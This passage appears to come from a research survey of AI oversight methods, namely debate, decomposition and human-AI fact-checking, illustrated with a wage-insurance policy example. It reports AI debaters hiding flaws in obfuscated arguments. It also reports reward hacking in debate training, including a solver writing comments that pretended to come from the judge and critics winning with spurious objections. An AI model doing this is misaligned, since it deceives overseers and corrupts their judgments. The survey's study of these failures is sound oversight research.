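The proof uses cross-examination. The adviser writes out every step of its calculation, and the opponent points to one step it says is wrong. The judge reads the pointer, the result of that step and the two values that went into it. For a calculation of a million steps, the pointer takes 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is just over a million, so she reads about 23 bits in total. Doubling the length of the calculation adds one more bit. She could hardly read fewer, since any problem whose answer depends on all n bits of the question requires reading at least log₂ n bits,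 and picking bits at random reduces this by about three bits at most.

Suppose the wage-insurance model is a spreadsheet with a million cells. An official could check its arithmetic by looking at only the cell the opponent names and the two cells that feed it. Like a proof checker, this method checks only the calculation, not inputs such as how strongly jobseekers respond to the top-up. The theorem also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so that an opponent can always find the bad cell.

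### Flaws that nobody can find

Real opponents cannot always find the flaw in an argument. When Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics questions, they found that a debater defending a wrong answer could often build an argument with so many steps that its fatal error was very hard to find, even for someone who knew there was one. They called this an obfuscated argument.

The simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Quick tests prove that it is the product of smaller numbers, but nobody has found them. A dishonest adviser claims that it has no smaller factors, and splits this into two claims, that there are none below some number X and none above it. The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false. But an opponent who could reliably identify a false one each time the range was split again could factor the number.

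Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe for defending any false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and defends F with two subclaims, "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of them is false. If A is true, the second is false. Otherwise the first is false, and the second counts as true because its condition isn't met. The debater then splits each subclaim the same way. After ten rounds the argument has 1,024 leaves, of which one is false, so a leaf picked at random is true 99.9% of the time.

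Similarly, an adviser defending a wage-insurance scheme that does not work might claim that wage offers held steady in the regions that tried it, and that if they held steady, the scheme must explain the extra jobs. The opponent may know from a failed scheme abroad that the conclusion is wrong, but not know which of the two claims to challenge.

The judge cannot distrust every long argument with no visible flaw, because honest arguments often look the same, and a dishonest opponent can always say that there must be a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano drew up partial trees of claims supporting the correct answers to two of their physics questions. With less than half of each tree filled in, there were already about 30 claims, and a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a leaf to side with the honest debater.

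Barnes and Christiano argue that if the honest debater has only ordinary computing power, the class of questions a judge can safely settle shrinks from PSPACE to MA, which is roughly NP with a judge who may toss coins. This removes most of the theoretical gain from debate. The judge can then trust an argument only if it is small enough for a search to find a single flaw, or robust enough to hold up unless it has many flaws.

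### Estimating where the flaw might be

A newer procedure relies on robust arguments and no longer asks the opponent to find the flaw. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed it in 2025, and a version with three more authors followed: Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. The prover defends an answer, and the estimator only assigns probabilities. In outline, a debate goes like this:

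1. The prover states its answer, and the estimator gives a probability that the original claim is true.
2. The prover splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely each combination of them is.
4. The prover picks one subclaim to pursue and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. The two repeat this until they reach a claim small enough for the judge, who settles it.

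The prover earns points when it correctly predicts the direction of the estimator's errors, and bigger errors earn more. Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can assign each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and still reject the original claim, on the grounds that exactly one subclaim is false. Any subclaim the prover picks is probably true, in which case the estimator was off by only ten percentage points. If the prover obfuscates again at the next level, the error shrinks to about one percentage point. Hiding the flaw from everyone no longer helps the prover, because it must know where the flaw is to score well.

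The main theorem has two halves. An honest prover who can answer every subclaim, and whose argument is stable in a sense explained below, can expect a score of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ against any estimator. Here d is the number of levels and ρ measures how fragile the argument is. And for every prover, honest or not, there is an estimator with only moderately more computing power that holds its average score to

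(share of questions the prover answers correctly) / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η is a small margin that shrinks as the estimator computes more. A prover who is right on half the questions can therefore earn only about half of what an honest one is guaranteed. Training on this score should favour correct answers, although the second guarantee holds on average over many questions and not for each one.

An argument is ρ-stable if changing the answer to each subclaim with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. Suppose a ministry accepts a claim if most of 60 studies support it, and 40 do. At least ten of those 40, or a quarter, would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs all 50 of its subclaims to be true, an error in any one of them overturns it, so ρ is 50.

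Accepting good arguments requires stability, but protecting against bad ones does not. A correct argument may lose if it is too fragile, but a dishonest prover gains nothing by making its own argument fragile. The original definition of stability was faulty and caused an error in the main theorem, which the three new authors found and fixed in the 2026 version.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives a simpler procedure. The opponent first checks how sensitive the adviser's conclusion is to errors in its subclaims. If it is too sensitive, the adviser loses at once. Otherwise the opponent picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on the argument's structure, and the debate continues there. If the conclusion is false, the chance of picking a false subclaim is at least 1/ρ.

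| How the adviser supports the claim | ρ | Smallest chance of picking a false subclaim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most studies must agree, and 40 of 60 do | 4 | 1 in 4 |
| All of four subclaims must hold | 4 | 1 in 4 |
| Most papers must agree, and 50 of 99 do | 50 | 1 in 50 |
| All of 50 subclaims must hold | 50 | 1 in 50 |

The chances of catching an error at each level multiply. Suppose a claim needs four subclaims, each resting on 40 favourable studies out of 60. One run catches a false claim at least one time in 16, so 47 runs catch it with 95% probability. Unlike the earlier guarantee, this one holds for every individual question, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does.

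Li and colleagues also proved that no procedure can do fundamentally better if it can only question human judges and has no access to how they decide. The number of questions needed, including any the opponent asks on the judge's behalf, grows in proportion to ρᵈ. For 50 necessary subclaims, that means about as many questions as there are leaves. Arranging the subclaims in pairs does not help, because six levels with a sensitivity of 2 give 2⁶, or 64.

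A ministry can act on this result without running a debate, by rejecting a report whose conclusion depends on 50 separate claims all being true and asking for one whose conclusion would hold even if several claims were false. A second adviser may be unnecessary when the argument is this robust. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, constructed efficient ways to check a single adviser when a few wrong human answers would not change the outcome.

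### What policy questions do to the assumptions

Subclaims about an economy interact. Employers may ignore wage insurance in a pilot with 1,000 people, because hardly any applicants have it, but they might cut wages under a national scheme that covers most applicants. So "employers did not cut wages in the pilot" and "everyone will be covered" can both be true while the conclusion that a national scheme would leave wages unchanged is false. Prover-estimator debate can handle such interactions within one split, because the estimator gives probabilities for combinations of subclaims. But the computation required grows as 2³ᑫ for q subclaims, a factor of about a billion for ten. The adviser therefore has to split each claim into only a few subclaims at a time, and it may put two that interact on different branches. The opponent then has to notice the interaction and object to the split.

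Expert knowledge may not be divisible into steps. A labour economist who has read hundreds of evaluations may rightly doubt a forecast but be unable to justify the doubt with anything a minister could check. Barnes and Christiano distinguish knowledge reached by step-by-step reasoning, which debate can test, from knowledge learned from many examples, which it mostly cannot. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI's advantage over people is likely to lie largely in knowledge learned from examples, whereas the complexity results assume that it lies in computing power.

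They also studied AI systems that learn from a judge's verdicts, and found that each of the judge's mistakes can lead the learner to make several. For any number d above 1, there are problems on which the best learner makes d mistakes if the judge is always right, but a number proportional to d × k if she errs k times. In standard models of learning from labelled examples, k wrong labels add only a little more than k mistakes in the long run. The d × k result is a worst case, but it is a reason to worry about training a policy adviser on the verdicts of tired officials.

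Value judgements cause a different problem. Zhang and colleagues restrict their model to statements that are definitely true or false, which excludes "the top-ups are worth the money". Most proofs about debate instead treat the human's answer as correct by definition. For a leaf like this one, they guarantee only that the result matches the judge's values, so two ministers with different values could judge the same flawless debate and reach opposite decisions. Debate could still be useful, since an opponent can point out when the adviser has presented a value judgement as fact.

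Forecasts depend on facts that do not exist yet, so the ministry cannot check next year's employment rate on the day it has to decide. Irving and colleagues observe a similar problem with a coin toss, which two agents cannot usefully debate if nobody ever reveals the result. They suggest rewarding a debater who admits ignorance and can justify it, which would at least discourage an adviser from presenting 53% as certain.

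Economic simulations make this harder because they include random shocks. Suppose the adviser presents one simulated year, month by month, and picks each month's shock from the most favourable quarter of possibilities. No single month looks suspicious, so the opponent has no false step to point to, but twelve such months in a row would occur by chance in only one in about 17 million simulated years. The ministry could prevent this by fixing the random numbers in advance, but Irving and colleagues doubt that real AI systems could learn to debate under that rule, and they left the problem open.

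## Laboratory experiments: AI systems arguing opposite sides before a human judge

Irving and colleagues hoped that experiments would show whether it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. In a typical experiment, two debaters argue for different answers to a question, and a judge chooses between them. The researchers know which answer is right and count how often the judge picks it. They compare the result with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which in most experiments is the wrong one half the time. Zhang and colleagues observe that anyone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a judge in consultancy. A minister with one AI adviser is also in this position.

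In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), judges had 90 seconds with a long story, and written arguments for both answers did not help them. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments and still found no gain. Debate did better when judges could not see the story at all. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people argued about stories that only they had read, quoting short passages as evidence. Judges were right 84% of the time, against 74% with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer. The difference disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan,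 Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used stronger AI debaters, and human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% unaided. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested AI judges on nine kinds of task. Debate beat consultancy on all of them, but it clearly beat a judge working alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see.

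A minister with no time to read a 90-page analysis is in a similar position to a judge who cannot see the story, so there is fairly good evidence that debate helps when the material is too long to read. Researchers needed different experiments to test whether it helps a judge who lacks expertise or has already made up her mind.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants acted as judges of whether claims were true, for example that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. GPT-4o played the debaters in 448 debate sessions and the lone adviser in 448 consultancy sessions. It had scientific sources to cite, and the judges could ask it questions over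 three rounds. The judges gave an answer before and after each session.

| Judges | Right before and after debate | Right before and after consultancy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups, while consultancy lowered it among mainstream judges and raised it among sceptical judges. Debate's final lead over consultancy was 15 points among mainstream judges, which is too large to put down to chance. Its lead among sceptics was under five points, which could be due to chance, so Rahman and colleagues did not establish that two debaters are better than one adviser for people who distrusted the scientific consensus. The 896 sessions also came from the same 68 people, so they are weaker evidence than sessions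 with 896 separate judges would be.

The average for consultancy hides how much depended on which answer the adviser was defending.

| Judge's first answer | Answer the adviser argued for | Sessions | Judge right at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | 135 | 89.6% |
| Right | Wrong | 140 | 49.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 83 | 74.7% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 90 | 18.9% |

Judges who began with the right answer kept it only 49.3% of the time after a lone adviser spent three rounds arguing for the wrong one. The figure was 39.5% for judges with mainstream views and 60.9% for sceptics.

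But real advisers are not wrong half the time, and the comparison depends on how often they are wrong. With the rows combined, judges ended up right in 84% of sessions when the adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong. If they had responded the same way to an adviser who was right 90% of the time, they would have been right about 79% of the time, which is better than they did with debate. A judge who always believed that adviser would do better still. The two methods do equally well when the adviser is right about 70% of the time. Debate is therefore most useful when the adviser is poor or when nobody knows how good it is. To decide whether to use debate, a ministry needs some idea of its adviser's track record.

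Letting the adviser choose its own answer makes the comparison more realistic. When Kenton and colleagues did this in 2024, the AI judges found the adviser just as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right. Adding an opponent made the judges slightly worse at accepting right answers but much better at rejecting wrong ones. A ministry would probably accept that trade-off for an expensive or irreversible policy, though perhaps not for a small pilot.

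Judges were also much too confident after consultancy, in which they talked to only one adviser. Rahman and colleagues calculated a Brier score of 0.335 for the judges after consultancy, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% every time. After debate, the score was 0.231. A minister who consults only one adviser might also be overconfident.

### When the judge knows little about the subject

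*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., October 2026) reported five experiments with 507 people. The questions covered ten scientific topics that few people know much about, such as mirror-image molecules and supersonic aircraft. One question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which it did, or funded research into them and then gave up. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three short turns each, with no hidden text to quote from. This setup is closer to the position of a ministry without a labour economist.

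Of the 92 people who judged these debates, 41.3% had the right answer beforehand and 57.6% afterwards. Among the 80 who talked to a single adviser instead, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that chance could easily explain. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

Debate seems to have helped people tell the right answer from the wrong one, while consultancy mostly unsettled them. The debate group began ten percentage points lower, so part of its gain could be a recovery from an unlucky start. But if people had just guessed again, those who began right would have switched as readily as those who began wrong. Instead, 19 of the 54 people who began wrong switched to the right answer, and only 4 of the 38 who began right switched to the wrong one. In the consultancy group, 16 of 39 switched to the right answer and 18 of 41 to the wrong one, which is what one would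 expect if the conversation had nothing to do with the truth.

Still, 57.6% accuracy is poor. A minister who followed a judge like these would make the wrong choice more than four times in ten. With only 92 judges, the difference from 50% could also be due to chance. Judges who started with a false general belief about the topic improved most, from 20.0% to 44.4%, but were still wrong more often than right.

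Carro and colleagues also tested whether the benefit carries over to related questions. Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, again not clearly better than chance. A minister who hears a good debate about the scheme's effect on wages may therefore still not understand its effect on employment.

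### Voting, discussion and AI judges

Panels of judges did better than individuals. After the judges had answered, Carro and colleagues grouped those who had read the same debate into 72 panels of three and combined their votes. The panel members never met. The majority was right on 43.1% of panels before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to the more confident judges raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

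Majority voting alone explains most of this gain, since three independent judges who are each right 60% of the time are right 65% of the time by majority vote. Weighting votes by confidence beat a plain majority by two panels out of 72, which is far too small a difference to recommend it.

In another experiment, small groups discussed the debate for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy did not improve (63.0% before, 62.2% after), but their confidence rose from 66 to 71. A ministry that wants several officials to judge a debate should therefore collect their verdicts separately before letting them talk. It could also postpone a decision when the officials are unsure. Of the judges who were at least 85% sure after the debate, 75% were right, but only 28% of judges were that sure, so the ministry would need other evidence for its remaining decisions.

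AI judges cost much less than officials, but the results for them are mixed. In the COVID-19 experiments, Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o judges the backgrounds and beliefs of their human participants. After debate, these judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the participants. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, too large a drop to be chance. These models already answered most questions correctly without debate, so there were more right answers for debate to overturn than wrong ones to correct.

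Carro and colleagues had panels of three identical AI judges discuss a debate, after instructing some copies of Sonnet 4 to start with a true belief about the topic and others with a false one. A copy in the minority with a true starting belief gave up the right answer 25.8% of the time, while one with a false starting belief switched to it only 17.7% of the time. In panels that mixed different models, the pattern reversed, and discussion improved the accuracy of seven-member mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. The mixed panels also had more varied personas, so the mix of models may not fully explain the improvement. But the result is consistent with Goldman's point that agreement among copies adds little, and it suggests that discussion among copies can do harm.

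### When an opponent is worth having

Part of the benefit of debate may come from hearing both sides. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) compared debate with "double consultancy", in which an AI judge reads a separate case for each answer and the two advisers never reply to each other. On easier questions, the judge was right 73.5% of the time with one adviser, 82.2% with two separate cases and 82.5% with debate. On harder questions, the figures were 56.7%, 62.0% and 65.7%. Letting the advisers reply to each other therefore made almost no difference on the easier questions and a modest difference on the harder ones. A ministry could get much of the benefit by commissioning one AI memo for wage insurance and another against it.

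Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when an opponent helps. A stronger model proposed solutions to programming and logic problems, and a critic was free to agree or disagree. A weaker AI judge could see both the whole problem and the proposed solution. In three of the five pairings of model and judge they tried, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Scores rose mainly because judges approved fewer wrong solutions. In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference.

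A critic helped only when it could tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge could alone, and being better at solving the problems was not enough. The judge also had to check the critic's objections, which the judges that gained nothing mostly failed to do. One of them did its own checking in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts it reached without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% of those it reached with one. It had started to summarise the disagreement instead of settling it.

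Elasky and colleagues also found that rebuttals added nothing. One independent criticism gave nearly all the benefit and cost less than a full debate. They tested only five pairings, and the three that benefited also involved the most capable models, so general ability could be part of the explanation. But their condition is easy to test in advance. A ministry could plant errors in some old policy evaluations, ask its own officials and an AI critic to find them, and use the critic only if it finds more than they do. The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, since a critic that is good at finding arithmetic mistakes may not catch a bad assumption about employers.

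### Training AI systems to debate

All the experiments so far test whether a debate helps the judge reach a verdict. Irving and colleagues also intended debate as a way to train AI systems, with the judge's verdicts as the reward. Judges make mistakes, and a system trained on their verdicts can learn to exploit those mistakes without getting better at the task, which is called reward hacking.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether an opponent prevents it. They trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. Each round went as follows:

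1. The model, acting as the solver, writes a solution.
2. The same model, acting as the critic, writes a short argument that the solution is wrong.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the solver's answer is right.
4. The solver earns the share of votes in its favour and the critic earns the rest. With six votes out of eight, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

The comparison model trained in the same way but without a critic. For both models, the researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress. The solver's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without one. A third model, which trained directly on the correct answers, reached 77.3%, a rough ceiling for what any judge could achieve. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the ordinary method and that ceiling, although the gap was only 4.7 percentage points.

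The results after accuracy peaked are more important. With a critic, the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak through much more training. Without one, its rewards kept rising while its answers got worse, and it began writing comments that pretended to come from the judge. A developer with an answer key can stop training when accuracy is highest, but nobody has an answer key for policy advice, so a method that doesn't depend on stopping at the right time is very useful. A ministry buying an AI adviser could reasonably ask how its developer trained it and who judged the answers.

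This success depended on limiting the length of the critic's arguments. In early runs without a word limit, its criticisms grew longer and it soon won almost every exchange, whether or not the solution was right, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of 50 to 150 words fixed this, but they leave little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that, without such limits, AI systems will learn to fool the judge. They also cite a similar experiment by other researchers in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

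The critic's incentives also overrode its instructions. Some critics had been told to confirm correct solutions and raise only real flaws. They often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, because conceding earned no reward. An objection from such a critic is weak evidence of a flaw, since the critic would have objected anyway, so the judge has to assess the content of the objection.

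These results are compatible with those of Elasky and colleagues, although the two groups measured different things. The trained model began slightly below the judge's level in mathematics and soon passed it, so for most of the training the critic probably knew something the judge did not. The two groups' results differ on rebuttals. When Kenton and colleagues deliberately weakened their judge, letting the solver answer the critic made training more robust. Judges may need to hear the solver's reply only when they can't check the criticism themselves.

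No human judged any of these training debates, and human judges have their own weaknesses. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on detective stories in which presentation style alone moved the verdicts of 369 judges by 8.6 percentage points on average.

### Devil's advocates, red teams and a science court

Long before AI, organisations appointed devil's advocates to argue against the plan that everyone else favoured. Charles Schwenk reviewed the laboratory studies in 1990, in *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making*, and concluded that people decide better with a devil's advocate than with an expert's recommendation alone. His comparison is roughly the one between debate and consultancy in the AI experiments.

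An advocate's sincerity seems to matter. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that groups produced more original ideas when a member really disagreed than when a member was only told to disagree. Most AI debate experiments assign the sides, so at least one debater has to defend an answer it would not have chosen. The critic in the programming and logic experiments was free to agree with the solution, which makes its disagreement more informative. A ministry can easily give its second AI system the same freedom by asking it whether wage insurance would work before telling it which side to argue.

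Red teams are groups that attack a plan or an assessment from outside, and most of the evidence about them comes from case histories. In 1976, the CIA gave a group of outside experts, known as Team B, the same intelligence on Soviet forces that its own analysts had used. Team B, whose members were picked partly for their hawkish views, reached much more alarming conclusions than the analysts had, and many of its estimates later turned out to be too high. An opponent can substantially change a judge's opinion without being right, and in this case the errors took years to discover.

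The science court is the closest human precedent for AI debate. The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed it in 1967 for technical disputes that affect public policy. Scientists on each side would present evidence and cross-examine each other before a panel of scientists from neighbouring fields. The panel would rule only on the facts and leave value judgements to elected politicians. A government task force recommended trying the idea in 1976, but the federal government never held a science court. The governor of Minnesota offered one in a dispute over a power line, but the parties never agreed on its terms. Nobody knows, therefore, whether a science court would have improved decisions. Its history suggests that getting opponents to agree on the question is a large part of the work. The AI experiments skip this step because the researchers write the questions themselves.

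### Every question had an answer key

Researchers can score a judge only if they know the right answer, so every question in the AI experiments had a known answer. None of the questions was about which policy to choose. In the COVID-19 experiments, for instance, judges decided whether a claim about masks was true, not whether a government should require masks.

In the reading experiments, the questions have known answers, and a skilled honest debater can quote the passage in the story that settles the matter. A policy forecast has no such passage to quote. Two debaters could cite the same three foreign schemes, both reason well and still disagree, because the evidence does not decide the question. A judge who has to name a winner anyway may learn which side argued better without learning anything about wage insurance.

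When the researchers assigned the two answers, they also made sure that one was right, but in a policy debate both sides can be wrong. Suppose one AI system argues that wage insurance will raise re-employment from 50% to 53% and the other argues that it will make no difference. The scheme might lower it to 49% by encouraging people to take jobs they soon leave. The better debater could win and the government would still get a bad policy. Allowing the judge to reject both sides would help, but the experiments above give little evidence of how well she would do it.

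Carro and colleagues deliberately left out disputes about values. They avoided politically divisive questions because these often have no agreed answer, so a change in a judge's opinion would not show that her judgement had improved. Kenton and colleagues warn that on subjective questions an AI judge may be much worse at telling a sound argument from a merely persuasive one.

The debates were also short. Debaters on scientific topics had at most 300 words each, and a typical COVID-19 session lasted 11 minutes. Barnes and Christiano's obfuscated arguments need many steps to hide a flaw, and these debates left little room for them. Good results in these experiments therefore don't show that debate would help a judge evaluate a 90-page analysis with an error nobody can locate.

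A more relevant experiment could use finished randomised trials whose results have not yet been published. AI systems would argue about whether each programme had worked, officials would decide which side was right, and researchers would check those verdicts once the results were published. The officials would have to assess real claims about cause and effect, with incomplete evidence and no passage to quote. The experiment would still not address whether a programme that worked was worth paying for.

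## Laboratory experiments: checking a claim in pieces

In a debate, the opponent chooses which part of an argument the judge examines. Decomposition can also work without that choice if different people each check one piece and a fixed rule combines their verdicts into a verdict on the whole. Ought, a non-profit research group, tested this idea in 2019 under the name factored evaluation.

### One step per judge

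In experiments by Ought (2020), an expert read a whole film review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then defended the claim in either case, using subclaims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine the argument. Each judge saw a single step, such as one subclaim with its quotations. A claim passed only if the judges thought every step was probably valid.

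Ought collected 2,722 judgments on 49 claims. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With the largest arguments, the procedure accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones, so it was right 69% of the time. That figure is inflated because Ought chose the cut-offs for combining judgments after seeing the results. Two other settings gave 59% and 55%, while rejecting every claim would have scored 51%. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step.

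With a moderate cut-off, nine false claims passed, and in eight of them the judges overlooked missing evidence. One of these claims was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. Its subclaims were that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The opposing expert could not point this out because the rules allowed only quotations, which cannot show that evidence is missing.

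Ought hoped to show that larger arguments would give better results, but it ended the experiments in late 2019 and built Elicit, a tool for forecasters that later became a separate company.

OpenAI tried decomposition on a larger scale in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021). They trained GPT-3 to summarise short passages of a novel, then to summarise groups of those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. People judged each summary only against the passage or summaries it was based on, so they could train the model without reading the books. Collecting the same data from people who had read the books would have cost over 50 times as much per example.

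For the final test, two people read each of 40 new books and rated the summaries out of seven. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored six, as did some written by people, but the model's average rating was clearly lower. Ratings for whole books were also lower than ratings at any single stage, because errors accumulated from one stage to the next. Officials who approve every section of a long analysis could similarly end up with a summary that anyone who had read the whole analysis would reject.

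Some errors came from missing context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, and the model, which saw only that passage, reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also worried that summaries could miss themes that build gradually across a book, such as growing resentment, because no single detail is important enough to include in a chapter summary. Summaries of the wage-insurance report could likewise omit that the data came from boom years if each chapter mentioned it only in passing.

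### Deferring to the AI

People who check an AI system's work usually know its conclusion, and this affects how they check. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a language model answered hard questions better than people or the model did alone. This looked like evidence that people can supervise a model that knows more than they do.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the transcripts and found a simpler explanation for the results on factual questions. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. They sent the model an average of 4.52 messages when they ended up right and 5.60 when they ended up wrong, and they did best when they sent none. This pattern did not appear on questions about long stories, so the explanation cannot account for all of Bowman's results.

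Suppose an official knows the answers to 40% of the questions, and the model is right on 70% of the others. Together they get 40% plus 70% of the remaining 60%, or 82%. The team scores higher than either member alone, but the official has caught no errors on questions she couldn't already answer. On questions so hard that she knows none of the answers, the team does exactly as well as the model alone.

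Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiments. In the main one, 106 people each answered 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question, knowing it was usually right, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also got a list from GPT-4 of things to look into. They were right 73% of the time with the list and 74% without it. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, so after roughly 1,700 hours of research, the participants did no better than if they had accepted every answer.

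Participants also became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. One wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

Finding nothing wrong should raise confidence a little, though. If research exposes a wrong answer 30% of the time and never casts doubt on a right one, finding nothing should raise confidence from 75% to 81%. The experiment cannot fully separate bias from research too weak to find the errors. On the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of GPT-4's suggestions would have helped. Either way, an official who reports that she checked a claim and found no problem has told the minister little, unless she has shown that she can find such problems when they exist.

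### Which claims to send to a person

People may do better if they check only the claims the AI is unsure about. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), using 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's chatbot. An AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web for evidence and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of runs that agreed. Several people also checked each sentence and decided by majority.

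| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI right | Majority of people right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above 62% | 1,638 | 92% | 82% |
| 62% or lower | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| All sentences | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

Using the AI's verdict above the cut-off and the people's verdict below it gave 89.3% accuracy, better than either alone. The gain is small and might be smaller on new sentences, because the researchers picked a cut-off that worked well on these.

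Jain and colleagues also tried nine ways of helping people with the sentences the AI found hard. Only showing them the search results and quoted evidence, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, raised their accuracy overall. It raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right and left it about the same when the AI was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate than they were without help when it was wrong, because they relied on it too much. Showing the AI's verdict with its confidence had a similar effect. Showing two opposing AI arguments made no difference, perhaps because people ignored them.

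With the evidence alone and majority voting, overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. But after more practice, the unaided accuracy of individual checkers rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the evidence no longer helped them. The version with reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate. A ministry that gives its officials an AI assistant should therefore keep testing whether it helps them.

These results suggest leaving a claim to the AI when it is confident and its confidence has proved reliable on similar claims, and giving the claim to a person when the AI is unsure and people have done better on such claims. Both conditions held for facts that people can look up online. They may not hold for a claim about how employers will react to wage insurance. Fifty runs of one model could all rest on the same wrong assumption, and officials may be no more accurate than the model.

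### Specialists who can only rule things out

Some questions cross so many fields that no single person can answer them. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, start from the observation that a specialist can often still rule out wrong answers. A cardiologist may not know what a patient has but may be sure it isn't heart disease.

Suppose an AI system has studied 300 sudden rises in local joblessness and classified the main cause of each as economic (a factory closed), medical (an illness spread) or legal (a licensing rule changed). The ministry has an economist, an epidemiologist and a lawyer. For each case, the ministry picks one of them at random and asks only whether the main cause lies in that person's field. In about 100 cases the specialist says yes, and the ministry learns the cause. In the rest, the specialist rules out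 one of the three causes.

Those 200 cases are enough to estimate the AI's accuracy. When the AI is right, it never names the cause that the specialist ruled out. When it is wrong, it has named one of the two wrong causes, and the specialist has ruled out one of the same two at random, so they coincide half the time. If the AI named the ruled-out cause in 30 of the 200 cases, it was probably wrong in about 60, which makes it 70% accurate. In general,

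accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2),

where K is the number of possible answers and q is the share of cases in which the AI avoided the ruled-out one. Here K is 3 and q is 0.85, so accuracy is 2 × 0.85 − 1, or 0.70.

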